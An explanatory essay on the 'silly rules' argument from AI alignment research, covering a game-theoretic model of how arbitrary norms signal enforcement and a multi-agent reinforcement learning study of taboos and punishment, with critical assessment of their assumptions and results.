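# The silly-rules argument: whether enforcing arbitrary norms makes a normative system robust, and whether that justifies enforcing costly ones

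## What silly rules are and what the argument claims

Human societies punish theft and violence, but they also punish people for wearing the wrong clothes, eating the wrong animal or making the wrong hand gesture. Rules against theft are easy to explain because theft harms the victim. Dress codes and food taboos are harder to explain, since people care a good deal about them and put effort into enforcing them even though nobody seems to lose anything when someone breaks one.

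The silly-rules argument is one answer to the puzzle. It comes from research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values. Alignment researchers became interested in norms because a machine that lives among people will have to learn their rules. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) proposed that apparently pointless rules help a group by showing its members whether the group still enforces its rules. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, January 2022) added that pointless rules also give members practice in enforcing. On either account, a rule with no use of its own can be worth having. It is a separate and harder question whether such a rule is still worth having, or right to enforce, when obeying it does somebody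 real harm.

### A group that polices itself

Both versions start from a group that has no police but does have a normative system, which is a practice of classing actions as punishable or not and punishing the punishable ones. The punishment may be mockery, exclusion, a fine or anything else that leaves the person punished worse off. Much of it is third-party punishment, imposed by someone the violation did not harm. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier report of the learning study, treats third-party punishment as a distinctively human habit. Other primates cooperate too, but on a smaller scale and through reciprocity. Third-party punishment lets a group deter acts that a victim could not deter alone.

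Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Barry Weingast, a political scientist, built a small model of why anyone would punish on a stranger's behalf. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), they describe two buyers and a seller who can trade repeatedly over many periods. Whenever the seller has a contract with a buyer, he can do something that benefits him and may harm her. She can punish him only by refusing to trade with him in the next period. The model assumes that a boycott by one buyer is too weak to deter the seller but that a boycott by both is strong enough. A cheated buyer therefore depends on the other buyer, who has not been harmed and loses out by refusing to trade.

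This can fail in two ways. The buyers may disagree about what counts as cheating, because each judges by private standards that nobody else can observe. And neither will boycott unless she expects the other to. Hadfield and Weingast's remedy is a shared classification, in which a public source labels acts as breach or not breach and everyone knows that everyone consults it. The source needs no power to punish. Medieval Iceland worked roughly like this, as Köster and colleagues describe it. A "law speaker" could publicly label acts unlawful, citizen juries declared violators outlaws, and ordinary citizens enforced the rulings by shunning outlaws or taking their property.

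The shared classification must also be worth defending. A buyer gives something up now when she punishes, so she takes part only if the classification matches her own judgment often enough that she prefers this order to having no deterrence. Hadfield and Weingast call this requirement universality, because the scheme collapses if either buyer finds it worthless. In a footnote, they add that the classification has to protect only the agents whose help the enforcement needs. That includes both buyers but not the seller, who only has to obey.

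Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply this framework to a larger group. The target (their word is "scofflaw") is the person who must comply with a rule or risk punishment, and the bystander is the third party who may or may not punish a violation. Whether a target complies depends on what sort of bystander is present, which members can learn only by watching.

### What makes a rule silly

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule important if one agent's obeying it directly benefits another. For example, a driver who keeps to the speed limit lowers other people's risk of an accident. They call a rule silly if obeying it gives no other agent any direct material benefit. Their example is a dress code that requires people to cover their heads in public. Onlookers may take offence at a bare head and may punish it, but the bare head itself leaves them materially no worse off.

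Three words in that definition limit which effects count. "Material" excludes offence. "Direct" excludes indirect effects, so a rule can still be silly if it has the indirect benefit that the argument attributes to silly rules. "Other" excludes effects on the person who obeys, so a rule can burden that person heavily and still be silly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that "silly" is a shocking label. They wanted to single out a class of rules that social scientists had mostly overlooked, because social scientists usually take one norm at a time, such as sharing, reciprocity or respect for property, and show how it supports cooperation. "Silly" describes a rule's direct payoff, not the sense or sincerity of the people who follow it. As Köster and colleagues note, people generally do not experience these rules as silly, and religious traditions are full of them. If the argument is right,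 members of a group have a sound reason to mind when someone breaks a silly rule, whether or not they could state that reason.

### The Awá and their arrows

People find it hard to see their own society's pointless rules as rules, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take their main example from an ethnography of the Awá, a small hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. Each man cuts his arrows to between 1.4 and 1.7 metres, depending on his height, and the group buries them with him when he dies. He uses only dark feathers and smokes every part of the arrow over a grill, including the feathers. He keeps finished arrows warm in smoke unless he has bundled them away in the rafters. Smoking may harden and straighten a wooden shaft, but it has no obvious benefit for feathers.

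The men also make far more arrows than they need. The ethnographers counted 402 arrows carried and 9 used over nine foraging trips in one season. The hunters shot most of their game with a shotgun.

An AI system that learned arrow-making by watching the men work may infer that the only purpose is to make a working arrow, and drop the smoked feathers and the rule about colour as waste. Its arrows would work well, but they would offend everyone in the village. The Awá use bright feathers in headbands and bracelets that women prepare and men wear in religious rituals, and the feathers belong to the world of spirits and ancestors. One man in the village does use bright feathers on his arrows, which are 2.3 metres long. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest.

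Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the mockery as the best evidence that these practices are rules and not just habits. This evidence is decent but thin, because it covers only length and colour, the two things this man does differently. For the smoked feathers and the surplus arrows, the case rests mainly on their apparent lack of function. The direction of causation is also unclear. The ethnographers call the strange arrows "another sign" of the man's lost Awá identity, which suggests that he may already have been an outsider for other reasons.

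The ethnographers also explain the practice differently. Hernando, Politis and González Ruibal, who did the fieldwork between 2005 and 2009, conclude in *Ontology of the self and material culture* (2010) that neither function nor symbolism alone accounts for Awá arrow-making. In their view, making and using arrows is part of being an Awá man, which would help to explain why the craft has persisted while the group lost many of its other traditional technologies. This is compatible with the silly-rules argument, which concerns what a rule does for a group and can leave open what the rule means to its members. But it suggests that an Awá man who gave up his arrows would lose something the definition of a silly rule leaves out.

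### Hard cases

Driving on the left is an important rule, even though it seems arbitrary because driving on the right would work just as well. Once other drivers keep left, keeping left directly prevents collisions. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, and a norm as behaviour that a community encourages through a conventional pattern of approval and disapproval. Keeping left is both. Precedent determines which side people drive on, but the harm in breaking the rule is physical and would occur even if nobody disapproved.

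That suggests a rough test, which is to imagine the same act without the community's classification of it and see whether anyone else is still worse off. A driver on the wrong side still causes a crash. A guest who wears red to a funeral in a society with no views about funeral colours hurts nobody, and Köster and colleagues accordingly list the colour of funeral clothes among rules without direct effect on material well-being. The test is imperfect because, in a society that does have such views, the mourners' distress is real and would ordinarily count as harm. The definition excludes this distress because it is not material and exists only through the rule. A reader who thinks distress should count will count fewer rules as silly than Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do.

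Food rules raise a different difficulty, because people may not know what a rule does. The 2020 study gives the example of some Latin American groups who add a handful of ash to the pot when they cook maize. They can generally give no reason except tradition. The ash lets the body absorb more niacin, which helps prevent pellagra, a potentially fatal disease that causes diarrhoea, dermatitis and dementia. An outsider who didn't know this would wrongly call the rule silly. Köster and colleagues add that food taboos appear in every society and seem to include both protective and arbitrary ones, which a learner would struggle to tell apart.

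Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are not quite consistent on this point. Their abstract describes silly rules as having no *discernible* direct impact on welfare, which would make the ash rule silly until somebody discovered niacin. Their formal definition depends on whether a benefit exists, known or not. That is the better reading, because on the other one a rule could stop being silly just because people learned more about its effects. But it also means that nobody can be certain a given rule is silly. Circumstances can also change whether a rule is silly. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?*, an account of a talk that Hadfield gave in September 2020, gives the example of face masks. A year earlier, wearing one in public would have broken an unspoken rule of dress, but by the time of the talk it was "not silly at all".

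The learning study uses "important" in a wider sense than the strict 2018 definition, because it includes the welfare of the person who complies. A cook who adds ash to a shared pot protects the other people who eat from it, so the ash rule is important even on the strict definition. The important rule in the learning study is a taboo on a poisonous berry that harms only the agent that eats it, so the taboo would count as silly under the 2018 definition. The study's silly rule, a taboo on a harmless berry, is silly in both senses.

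These cases show why "arbitrary", "useless" and "costless" need to be distinguished, though they are often used together. A rule is arbitrary if different content would have served as well. It is useless, and therefore silly, if obeying it gives nobody else a direct material benefit. It is costless if nobody loses anything by obeying or enforcing it. Keeping left is arbitrary but useful. Wearing a black tie to a funeral is arbitrary and useless, and costs almost nothing for a guest who owns one. The Awá practice of making surplus arrows looks useless and takes up a good part of the working day, so the standard example of a silly rule is not costless. A costly arbitrary rule is a silly rule that imposes a real loss on the people who must obey it.

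### The argument in numbered steps

Scholars had already offered other explanations of silly rules. One is that they are easy signals of group membership, which help members cooperate. Another is that they are by-products of copying: people inherit many customs, cannot tell which ones matter, and so keep them all. Köster and colleagues grant that both explain something. But they object that a group that needed only a signal of membership, or was only copying, would do better with few rules that are burdensome to follow and enforce, whereas actual societies have many. They look for something that silly rules contribute to the working of the normative system itself.

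Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. Groups depend on bystanders to punish violations, and members are unsure that bystanders will.
2. What members see or learn when someone enforces a silly rule carries over to important rules.
3. Silly rules are cheap.
4. So having silly rules makes the group better off.

The argument depends on the uncertainty in (1). Members who already know how reliably their neighbours punish have nothing to learn from silly rules, and in the 2018 simulations the rules were then simply a burden. Premise (2) has two versions. For Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, if a bystander punishes someone for a bare head, that is evidence the bystander would also punish a thief. For Köster and colleagues, the skill of enforcement carries over, because catching and punishing a violator takes much the same ability whatever the rule, whereas compliance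 has to be learned separately for each one. A person could accept either version and reject the other.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state premise (3) openly, claiming the benefit only for silly rules that are "sufficiently cheap". By this they mean that a bystander loses little by showing that he will punish. The condition does not cover what the target loses. The conclusion in (4) is about the group as a whole, measured by whether it holds together or by its members' total reward, so it can be true even if some members do worse.

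Two further steps would extend the argument to rules that hurt.

5. The benefit to the group can outweigh a real cost to the targets.
6. If it does, people or AI agents may enforce the rule.

Step (5) is partly based on the learning study. Köster and colleagues write that faster learning of important rules can outweigh the "dead-weight loss" of a silly one, meaning a loss that is nobody else's gain. But they add up gains and losses over a population in which every agent can punish others one moment and be punished the next. Applying the same sum where one group obeys and another benefits requires a further assumption.

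Step (6) is a moral claim that needs moral premises missing from the first five steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not assert it. They ask how important it is for an AI system to help enforce silly rules, and whether a robot that helped enforce them might change what the rules mean and weaken them as signals, but they leave both questions to future research.

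## How arbitrary rules show whether a group enforces its rules

Office email illustrates the 2018 version of the argument. People in many workplaces expect a friendly tone and a closing "best regards", and may criticise or shun a colleague who leaves them out, although these courtesies add nothing to a message about when to hold a call. Hadfield (2018), in *We're going to live in a world of bots*, argues that people still learn from them, because colleagues who react when someone is rude will probably also react when someone breaks a promise. People can therefore use low-stakes encounters to decide whether to stay around for high-stakes ones.

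The idea predates the model. *Pervasive Spurious Normativity*, a conference talk by Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell (2016), began with the observation that people attach moral judgement to almost everything they do, including how they eat, talk and dress. By June 2018 the claim was more exact. In *Legible Normativity*, an abstract for a later conference, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) argued that people in a group with many silly rules find out faster and more accurately whether others enforce the important ones. The full paper sets this out as a game, building on the account of collective punishment in Hadfield and Weingast's *What is Law?* (2012).

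### One interaction, step by step

Some members of the group, called punishers, always punish a violation when they are the bystander. The others, non-punishers, never do, and members are otherwise identical. Nobody knows the share of punishers, θ (theta), but members do know the rules, the payoffs and the density, d, which is the share of interactions that fall under silly rules.

Each period runs as follows.

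1. Each member decides whether to take part. A member who stays out gets 0.
2. Those who take part pair up at random, and each pair draws a rule at random.
3. Each punisher pays a signalling cost, c, to show that she will punish violations. Everyone sees the signals.
4. Chance makes one member of the pair the victim and the other the bystander.
5. The players learn whether their rule is important or silly.
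6. The target obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it if she is not.
7. The victim and the bystander collect their payoffs.

Under an important rule, the victim gains an amount R if the target obeys and loses R if he does not. Under a silly rule, she gets 0 either way. The bystander never gains anything. Since punishers signal before they know their roles or the kind of rule, a punisher pays c in every interaction, and a non-punisher pays nothing. (The formula that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues print for the bystander has this backwards, because it gives a punisher a gain of c and charges a non-punisher. Their description in words is clearly what they meant.)

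Nobody gets punished in this game, because targets break rules only when they can get away with it. Members therefore learn about enforcement from the signals and from whether targets obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest thinking of the victim as someone who always punishes, but whose punishment works only if the bystander joins in, like the cheated buyer who needs the other buyer to join her boycott.

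A punisher signals before she learns whether the rule is silly, so she cannot save money by signalling only when something is at stake. A silly interaction therefore reveals exactly as much about her as an important one, and the victim risks nothing in the silly one. The content of the silly rule doesn't matter, because the rule only gives members an extra occasion to find out who is a punisher.

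### Whether to stay

A victim in an important interaction gains R with probability θ and loses R with probability 1−θ, so on average she gets (2θ−1)R. She gains 0.2R on average if 60% of members are punishers and loses 0.2R if 40% are. Leaving the group always yields 0, so, ignoring any payoff lost to signalling, a member who knew θ would stay if it was above one half and leave if it was below.

The threshold of one half comes from the assumption that a victim loses as much when a rule is broken as she gains when it is obeyed. If she lost twice as much as she gained, two thirds of bystanders would have to be punishers before she benefited from membership.

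Members do not know θ, so each faces an optimal stopping problem: she must decide how long to keep finding out. A member who leaves never comes back, even though she is allowed to, because she observes nothing new outside the group and so has no reason to change her mind. Each further interaction inside the group brings both a payoff and some information, so a sensible member may stay a little longer even when her estimate of θ has fallen below one half, since the next few interactions might show that she was wrong.

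### How members learn

A member's belief about θ is a Beta distribution described by two numbers, a and b, which work like a tally of the punishers and non-punishers she has met so far. Her estimate of θ is a/(a+b). She adds one to a when she meets a punisher and one to b when she meets a non-punisher. This counting follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

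The more experience a member's estimate is based on, the less one encounter changes it. A member who starts at 30:20 has an estimate of 30/50, or 0.6, and meeting a non-punisher lowers it only to 30/51, or about 0.59. A member who starts at 1.2:0.8 also has an estimate of 0.6, but meeting a non-punisher lowers it to 1.2/3, or 0.4. She now thinks that punishers are probably a minority and that the group may not be worth belonging to. If she had met a punisher instead, her estimate would have risen to 0.73.

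Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use 30:20 for a settled group and 1.2:0.8 for a group whose confidence has suffered a shock. Members of the shaken group still have the same best guess about the share of punishers, but they have lost the experience that supported it. A member at 30:20 sees less than a one-in-ten chance that punishers are a minority, while a member at 1.2:0.8 sees more than a one-in-three chance.

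In a sound group where θ is 0.6, four in ten members will meet a non-punisher first. If their beliefs are already shaken, that encounter wrongly pushes their estimates of θ below one half. More encounters would correct the mistake, but if every rule is important, each one risks a loss of R.

Silly rules provide encounters without that risk. At a density of 0.9, a member has ten interactions in the time she would otherwise have one, and on average nine of them are harmless. The table gives the chance that the estimate of a member who starts at 1.2:0.8 is on the wrong side of one half after one important interaction and after ten, assuming she keeps taking part throughout.

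| True share of punishers | Important interactions so far | Wrong with no silly rules | Wrong at d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 40% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 10 | 17% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 40% | 37% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 37% | 3% |

If her estimate is wrong, she may leave a good group, where the true share is 0.6, or stay in a bad one, where it is 0.4. Silly rules reduce both errors. The improvement is slower at first in the bad group because she starts with an estimate of 0.6 and has to lower it.

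### Extra interactions that displace nothing

A fair comparison between groups with many and few silly rules has to hold the important interactions constant. Otherwise a group with many silly rules might do badly only because its members spent less time on anything useful.

The complication is that members value later payoffs less than earlier ones. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, measures how much less, since a payoff one period from now is worth γ times the same payoff today. If silly interactions simply took up periods, they would push the important ones further into the future and make them worth less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by giving each density its own discount factor:

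γ_d = 1 − (1−d)(1−γ)

Their Proposition 1 states that, with this adjustment, the expected value of all future important interactions is the same at every density. To prove this, suppose an important interaction is worth U on average. With no silly rules, an endless stream of important interactions is worth U/(1−γ). At density d, only a fraction 1−d of interactions are important, so the stream is worth (1−d)U/(1−γ_d). The formula for γ_d makes these two values equal. For example, if γ and d are both 0.9, then γ_d is 0.99, and both values are 10U.

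In effect, the periods become shorter as the density rises. Ten interactions at a density of 0.9 take as long as one interaction at a density of 0, so the silly interactions are added to the important ones without replacing any. The model therefore does not account for silly rules that take time a member needs for something else.

Signalling still reduces a punisher's payoff after the adjustment. She loses c in every interaction, and there are 1/(1−d) interactions for each important one. Her loss per important interaction is therefore c when the density d is 0, 10c when it is 0.9 and 20c when it is 0.95.

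### When signalling is free

If c is zero, silly rules have no drawback in the model. For this case, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a result about how much the rules help. The result concerns the value of perfect information, which is how much a member could expect to gain by learning the true θ before deciding whether to stay.

This value can be roughly estimated for a member at 1.2:0.8 who must decide once and for all whether to stay. With no chance to learn more, she would stay and expect 0.2R from each important interaction in which she was the victim. If she first learned the true θ, she would leave if it was below one half, avoiding the losses and raising her expectation to about 0.36R. The information is therefore worth about 0.16R per interaction. It would be worth less than 0.01R to a member at 30:20, because she already has a good idea of θ.

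When signalling is free, the value of perfect information falls to zero as the density of silly rules approaches 1 (Proposition 2). In that limit, a member does as well as one who knew θ from the start, whatever she initially believed and however heavily she discounts the future.

The proof does not need to work out the best way for her to behave. It considers a simple plan in which she takes part for 1/√(1−d) interactions, counts punishers, and then decides for good whether to stay. As d approaches 1, two things happen to this plan:

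- The number of interactions she watches, 1/√(1−d), grows without limit, so her estimate of θ becomes as accurate as she likes.
- The number of important interactions among them is, on average, (1−d) times 1/√(1−d), which equals √(1−d). This shrinks to zero, so she risks almost nothing while she learns.

At a density of 0.99, she watches 10 interactions and can expect 0.1 of them to be important. At 0.9999, she watches 100 and can expect 0.01. As the density approaches 1, her knowledge becomes complete and the expected loss from acquiring it falls to zero. The best plan must do at least as well as this one but can do no better than knowing θ from the start, so its payoff approaches the payoff from knowing θ.

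Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a higher density of silly rules is strictly better when signalling is free. Their proposition supports a slightly weaker claim, because it covers only the limit where nearly all interactions are silly and does not compare, for example, a density of 0.3 with one of 0.4. The broader claim is still plausible, since a rational decision-maker can ignore free information and so cannot be hurt by it.

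The benefit of learning is limited, because nobody can do better than know θ exactly. But if signalling has any positive cost c, the cost per important interaction, c/(1−d), grows without limit as the density d approaches 1. At a high enough density, the cost to punishers therefore exceeds the benefit. The simulations test where the benefit outweighs the cost.

### The simulations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 members, with 1,000 groups at each setting. They set R to 1 and varied the signalling cost and the density, the latter up to 0.95. Each timestep was long enough for each member to expect one important interaction, so at a density of 0.9 a timestep contains ten interactions. A group survived as long as at least two members remained.

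The first simulations used settled groups, in which the true share of punishers was 0.6 and members' beliefs about that share started at 30:20. Membership was worthwhile, and members already had good reason to think so. The results supported the hypothesis that silly rules would only harm such groups. At a signalling cost of 0.02, groups with a high density of silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the lowest density kept their size to the end. As the cost fell, denser groups began to survive.

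A punisher is the victim in half of her interactions, so she earns 0.1 per timestep on average when the true share of punishers is 0.6. At a signalling cost of 0.02, signalling uses up that gain once the density reaches 0.8. Above that density, she loses more by signalling than she gains from the group, even though enough of its members are punishers. Non-punishers see the same signals without losing anything to signalling, so punishers have more reason to leave, and each one who leaves makes the group worse for those who stay.

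The robustness test changed only how confident members were in their estimate of the share of punishers. The true share was still 0.6, but members started with beliefs weighted 1.2:0.8, as if some event had made them discount most of their experience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected groups with more silly rules to withstand the shock better if the burden of signalling was low enough, and those groups did. About 75% of groups with a silly-rule density of 0.9 still existed after 250 timesteps, with an average of 50 members. At lower densities, the groups that survived lost most of their members before their size settled.

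This advantage is real but partial. Although the only thing wrong with these groups was their members' doubts, about a quarter of the dense ones collapsed and the average size fell to half of the original. The test also covers only one kind of unfounded doubt, in which members become unsure of a correct estimate. The simulations do not include a group whose members wrongly come to believe that most of the others are non-punishers, which is probably closer to what people mean by a loss of confidence. Proposition 2 suggests that silly rules would help there too when signalling is free, because it holds for any starting belief, but it does not show how many groups would survive at a realistic density and cost.

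In the test of adaptability, members' doubts about enforcement were justified. Members again started at 1.2:0.8, but the true share of punishers was only 0.4, so a member could expect to lose by staying. The signalling cost was very low, at 0.0005. Most of the high-density groups collapsed within a few timesteps, while the low-density ones took considerably longer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had predicted this difference and count it as a point in favour of silly rules.

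Silly rules can help keep one group together and break up another because they bring members' beliefs about enforcement closer to the truth. Members then stay if the group protects them and leave if it does not. Calling a fast collapse an advantage depends on assuming that a member who leaves is safe and gets a payoff of 0. If members had nowhere else to go, or if a struggling group could recruit more punishers given time, a slower collapse might be better for them.

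Together, the three experiments suggest that silly rules work like insurance. Enforcing them burdens punishers in quiet times, when everybody already knows how reliable enforcement is, but helps the group when people start to doubt it. Whether the rules are worthwhile overall depends on how often such doubt arises. The simulations do not settle this, because they run the quiet case and the cases with doubt separately and never follow one group through a long history with occasional shocks. Hadfield argues informally that groups face doubt all the time because innovation and globalisation keep unsettling people's sense of which rules work. That is believable for a large modern society, but less obvious for a small group whose members have known each other all their lives, and the argument is supposed to explain silly rules in such groups too.

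Some later summaries claim more than the model supports. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models learn norms, co-authored by Hadfield, cites the 2018 paper for the claim that silly rules are "essential to the stability of the normative system". In the simulations, silly rules help under particular conditions. Settled groups with few or no silly rules hold together well, and when signalling greatly reduces members' payoffs, silly rules destroy the group.

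Rohin Shah's assessment in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, seems about right. Shah liked the paper and thought its model captured the main features of an intuitive idea, but saw the model as a precise way to explain an effect rather than a close description of reality. The simulations show that the reasoning is coherent and that the effect can be large when signals impose little burden. They use no data from actual groups, so they cannot show that real silly rules exist for this reason.

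### What the model assumes

Five assumptions carry most of the weight.

**Types are fixed.** Members never switch between being punishers and non-punishers, whatever they see others do. They also treat the share of punishers as constant when they update their beliefs, although it can change as people leave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made this choice to keep the model tractable.

The model assumes that a punisher enforces silly and important rules alike, so the simulations cannot be evidence that those who enforce silly rules also enforce important ones.

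**Signals are public and honest.** Everyone can see who is a punisher, and a non-punisher cannot pretend to be one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rely here on an evolutionary model from Boyd et al. (2010), *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*. In that model, however, people signal their willingness to punish only once, when a group forms, and then punish only if enough others have signalled too. Boyd et al. also found that liars, who send the signal but leave the punishing to others, can spread unless sending it lowers the sender's payoff by more than a certain amount.

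That finding is in tension with the silly-rules argument, which needs signals to impose little burden. Both could hold, because a small burden repeated thousands of times may add up to enough to deter liars. But the 2018 model contains no liars, so it does not show that the burden could be small enough for silly rules to be worthwhile and still large enough for the signals to be believed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave targets out of the group to keep the model simple. Targets receive no payoffs and don't decide whether to stay, so the results leave out whatever they lose by obeying a rule. In a newspaper article, Hadfield calls for silly rules that are only a small burden "to enforce and follow", but the model includes only the burden of enforcing them.

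A member can leave before any interaction and receive a payoff of 0, with no penalty, no loss of property and no family left behind. Staying is therefore always voluntary, and members who find the signalling too burdensome can avoid it by leaving.

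## How arbitrary rules give practice in enforcement

In the 2018 model, everyone knows the rules from the start and a punisher never fails to punish. Real enforcement takes some skill. An enforcer has to notice that someone has broken a rule, reach him while it still matters and make him worse off, without punishing an innocent neighbour by mistake. In their 2020 preprint, Köster and colleagues proposed that silly rules give members more chances to practise these skills.

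The mechanism relies on enforcement being much the same skill for every rule, while compliance differs from rule to rule. Chasing someone is the same activity whether he stole a goat or wore the wrong hat, but to obey a rule people must recognise beforehand what would break it. A silly rule creates extra violations, which give members more practice at punishing, so they get better at it. When punishment follows violations quickly and reliably, learners can connect it more easily with what they did. They then learn to obey all the enforced rules sooner, including the important ones.

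### The berry world

Köster and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to take actions that bring it reward. Each agent was a small neural network that began by acting at random and had no concept of a rule or a punishment. It received only the coloured pixels around it and could only move, turn or fire a beam. The agents were far simpler than current language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about human norms before anyone tests them.

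A population had 12 agents, each learning separately. Each episode placed eight of them, drawn at random, in a small two-dimensional world for 1,000 time steps. The world grew 24 types of berry, each a different colour, and enough of them that agents had little need to compete. Eating a berry earned 4 points. Pink berries were poisonous, and from 100 steps after eating one, an agent earned only 1 point per berry. By then it had eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which one had caused the loss (a credit assignment problem).

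An agent could also fire a "punishing beam" at another agent nearby. An agent that ate a taboo berry was marked by a change of colour that the others could see but it could not. An agent lost 20 points each time it fired, but hitting a marked agent earned it 35 points and removed the mark.

| Event | Agent that acts | Agent it hits | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats a berry | +4 | – | +4 |
| Eats a berry after the poison takes effect | +1 | – | +1 |
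| Hits an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Hits a marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

The experiment compared three conditions:

- No rules: no berry is taboo, nobody gets a mark and hitting another agent always loses points.
- Important rule: the poisonous berry is taboo.
- Silly rule: the poisonous berry and one harmless berry are both taboo.

Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations under each of the two conditions with rules and five with no rules. The two taboos worked identically, so an agent could not tell the silly one from the important one unless it had learned what the poison did.

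The payoffs make enforcement hard to discover. An agent that cannot yet tell marked agents from unmarked ones gains 15 points when it hits a marked one and loses 20 otherwise. Firing therefore gains points on average only if more than four in seven of the agents it hits are marked. Early in training, an agent can easily learn to stop firing before it learns that hitting marked agents earns points. A second taboo puts more marked agents in the world, so more of an inexperienced agent's shots earn a reward.

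### What the agents learned

Without rules, agents did not learn to avoid the poison, and the time they spent poisoned never fell. In both conditions with rules it fell quickly, because the beam hit agents much sooner after they ate the berry than the poison took effect. Once the initial learning was over, groups with rules also earned more in total than groups without them, even after subtracting what they lost by punishing.

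The agents first learned to stop hitting unmarked agents. They then began hitting marked agents much more often, and only later ate fewer forbidden berries. Punishment then declined because there were fewer violators. Groups with the silly rule started out with more violations and more punishment, as expected with twice as many forbidden berries. But once their poisoning began to fall, it fell faster and further than in groups with only the important rule. Late in training, the silly-rule groups ate fewer forbidden berries in total.

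Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared the groups' earnings in each with a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would readily produce. Groups with the silly rule earned significantly more in the fourth period (t(28) = 3.94, p = 0.0005), the fifth (t(28) = 3.26, p = 0.003) and the sixth (t(28) = 2.43, p = 0.022). Because running ten tests makes a false positive more likely, a correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. After that correction, only the differences in the fourth and fifth periods remain significant.

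The gain therefore appears in the middle of training, roughly between 300 million and 600 million steps out of about a billion. The paper's abstract describes the result more broadly as an improvement in "overall returns". But the tests compare one period at a time, so they do not establish that a group with a silly rule earns more over all of training. They also do not show how many silly rules would be best, because they compare groups that have one with groups that have none.

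### Whether practice explains the gain

Since the conditions differed only in the extra taboo, the experiment is good evidence that the taboo caused the gain. It is harder to establish that the taboo did so by giving agents practice. To test this, Köster and colleagues compared populations within the same condition. If practice matters, populations that punish more in the first fifth of training should spend less time poisoned in the second fifth.

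With only the important rule, the correlation was strong (r = −0.79, p = 0.0004). With the silly rule it was also negative but much weaker (r = −0.39, p = 0.15), and with 15 populations a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. Köster and colleagues point out that all the silly-rule populations punished a lot early and suffered little poisoning later. That may explain the weaker correlation, since these populations varied less.

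They also tested agents one at a time. They copied each agent at 20 points in its training, stopped the copy from learning further, and put it in a room containing only a berry or a marked agent. They measured how many steps the copy took to eat the berry or fire at the agent, up to a limit of 30. Agents from the silly-rule condition were more inclined to punish the marked agent and less inclined to eat the poisonous berry. This is evidence that they had acquired both habits and were not just responding to a world with more violators in it.

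The correlations from these probes were again strong when the important rule was the only one (r = −0.86, p < 0.0001) and weaker when the silly rule was added (r = −0.46, p = 0.085). But such correlations could also arise if some populations learn everything faster because they start from different random networks. Those populations would learn early both to punish well and to avoid poison, even if learning one didn't help with the other. A more direct test would give agents extra practice at punishing without a second taboo, for example by marking some agents at random.

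Still, practice is the most natural explanation of the results. The extra taboo led first to more punishment and then to better avoidance of poison, which is the order this explanation requires.

### What the experimenters supplied

Agents in the simulation learned to punish because Köster and colleagues gave them a "hefty reward" for hitting violators. The researchers also decided which berries were taboo and marked the agents that broke the rule. The simulation shows that agents discover the reward sooner when there are more violations to practise on, but it does not explain why anyone would be motivated to punish. Köster and colleagues suggest several possible origins for this motive, including punishment of people who fail to punish, and rewards from victims to those who help them retaliate.

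They write that a benefit to the group does not by itself show that silly rules evolved because of it. An evolutionary account would also have to show that people who took no part in silly rules would not do better than their neighbours and gradually replace them. They also note that 12 agents are too few to represent a human society.

In the simulation, enforcement skill also necessarily carries over between rules, because eating either forbidden berry produces the same mark. An agent that has learned to chase marked agents can enforce both taboos without knowing what they are. Outside the simulation, people who want to punish a guest for wearing the wrong colour to a funeral must know which colour is wrong, just as guests must know it to comply. Experiments such as *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* can test how far people extend punishment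 from familiar violations to new ones.

In a summary for DeepMind's website, Köster and colleagues say the result is possible only because enforcing and complying are complex skills that need training. To punish, an agent has to find a violator, get within range and aim its beam. Yet they also want the beam to represent milder sanctions, such as criticism, mockery or a raised eyebrow. Raising an eyebrow takes little practice, although knowing when to do it may take a lot. The argument is therefore more convincing for sanctions that are hard to carry out than for the everyday disapproval that enforces most dress codes.

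Finally, each successful hit loses the group 20 points, because the punisher gives up 20 points to fire and the 35 it gains come from the violator. Poison lowers the value of a berry by 3 points, so the group recovers its loss only if the hit prevents that reduction for about seven berries. Hits for eating the harmless berry prevent no poisoning directly. They benefit the group only through what they teach agents, so the gain can't last once agents have learned it.

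### Agents that learn what to punish

Later models relax some of these assumptions. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues removed the fixed list of taboos. Each agent could see a public record of who had punished whom and in what circumstances, and used it to train a classifier, a part of its network that predicted whether the group would punish a given behaviour. The experimenters still supplied the incentive by giving an agent a bonus when its punishment matched the prediction and a penalty when it didn't.

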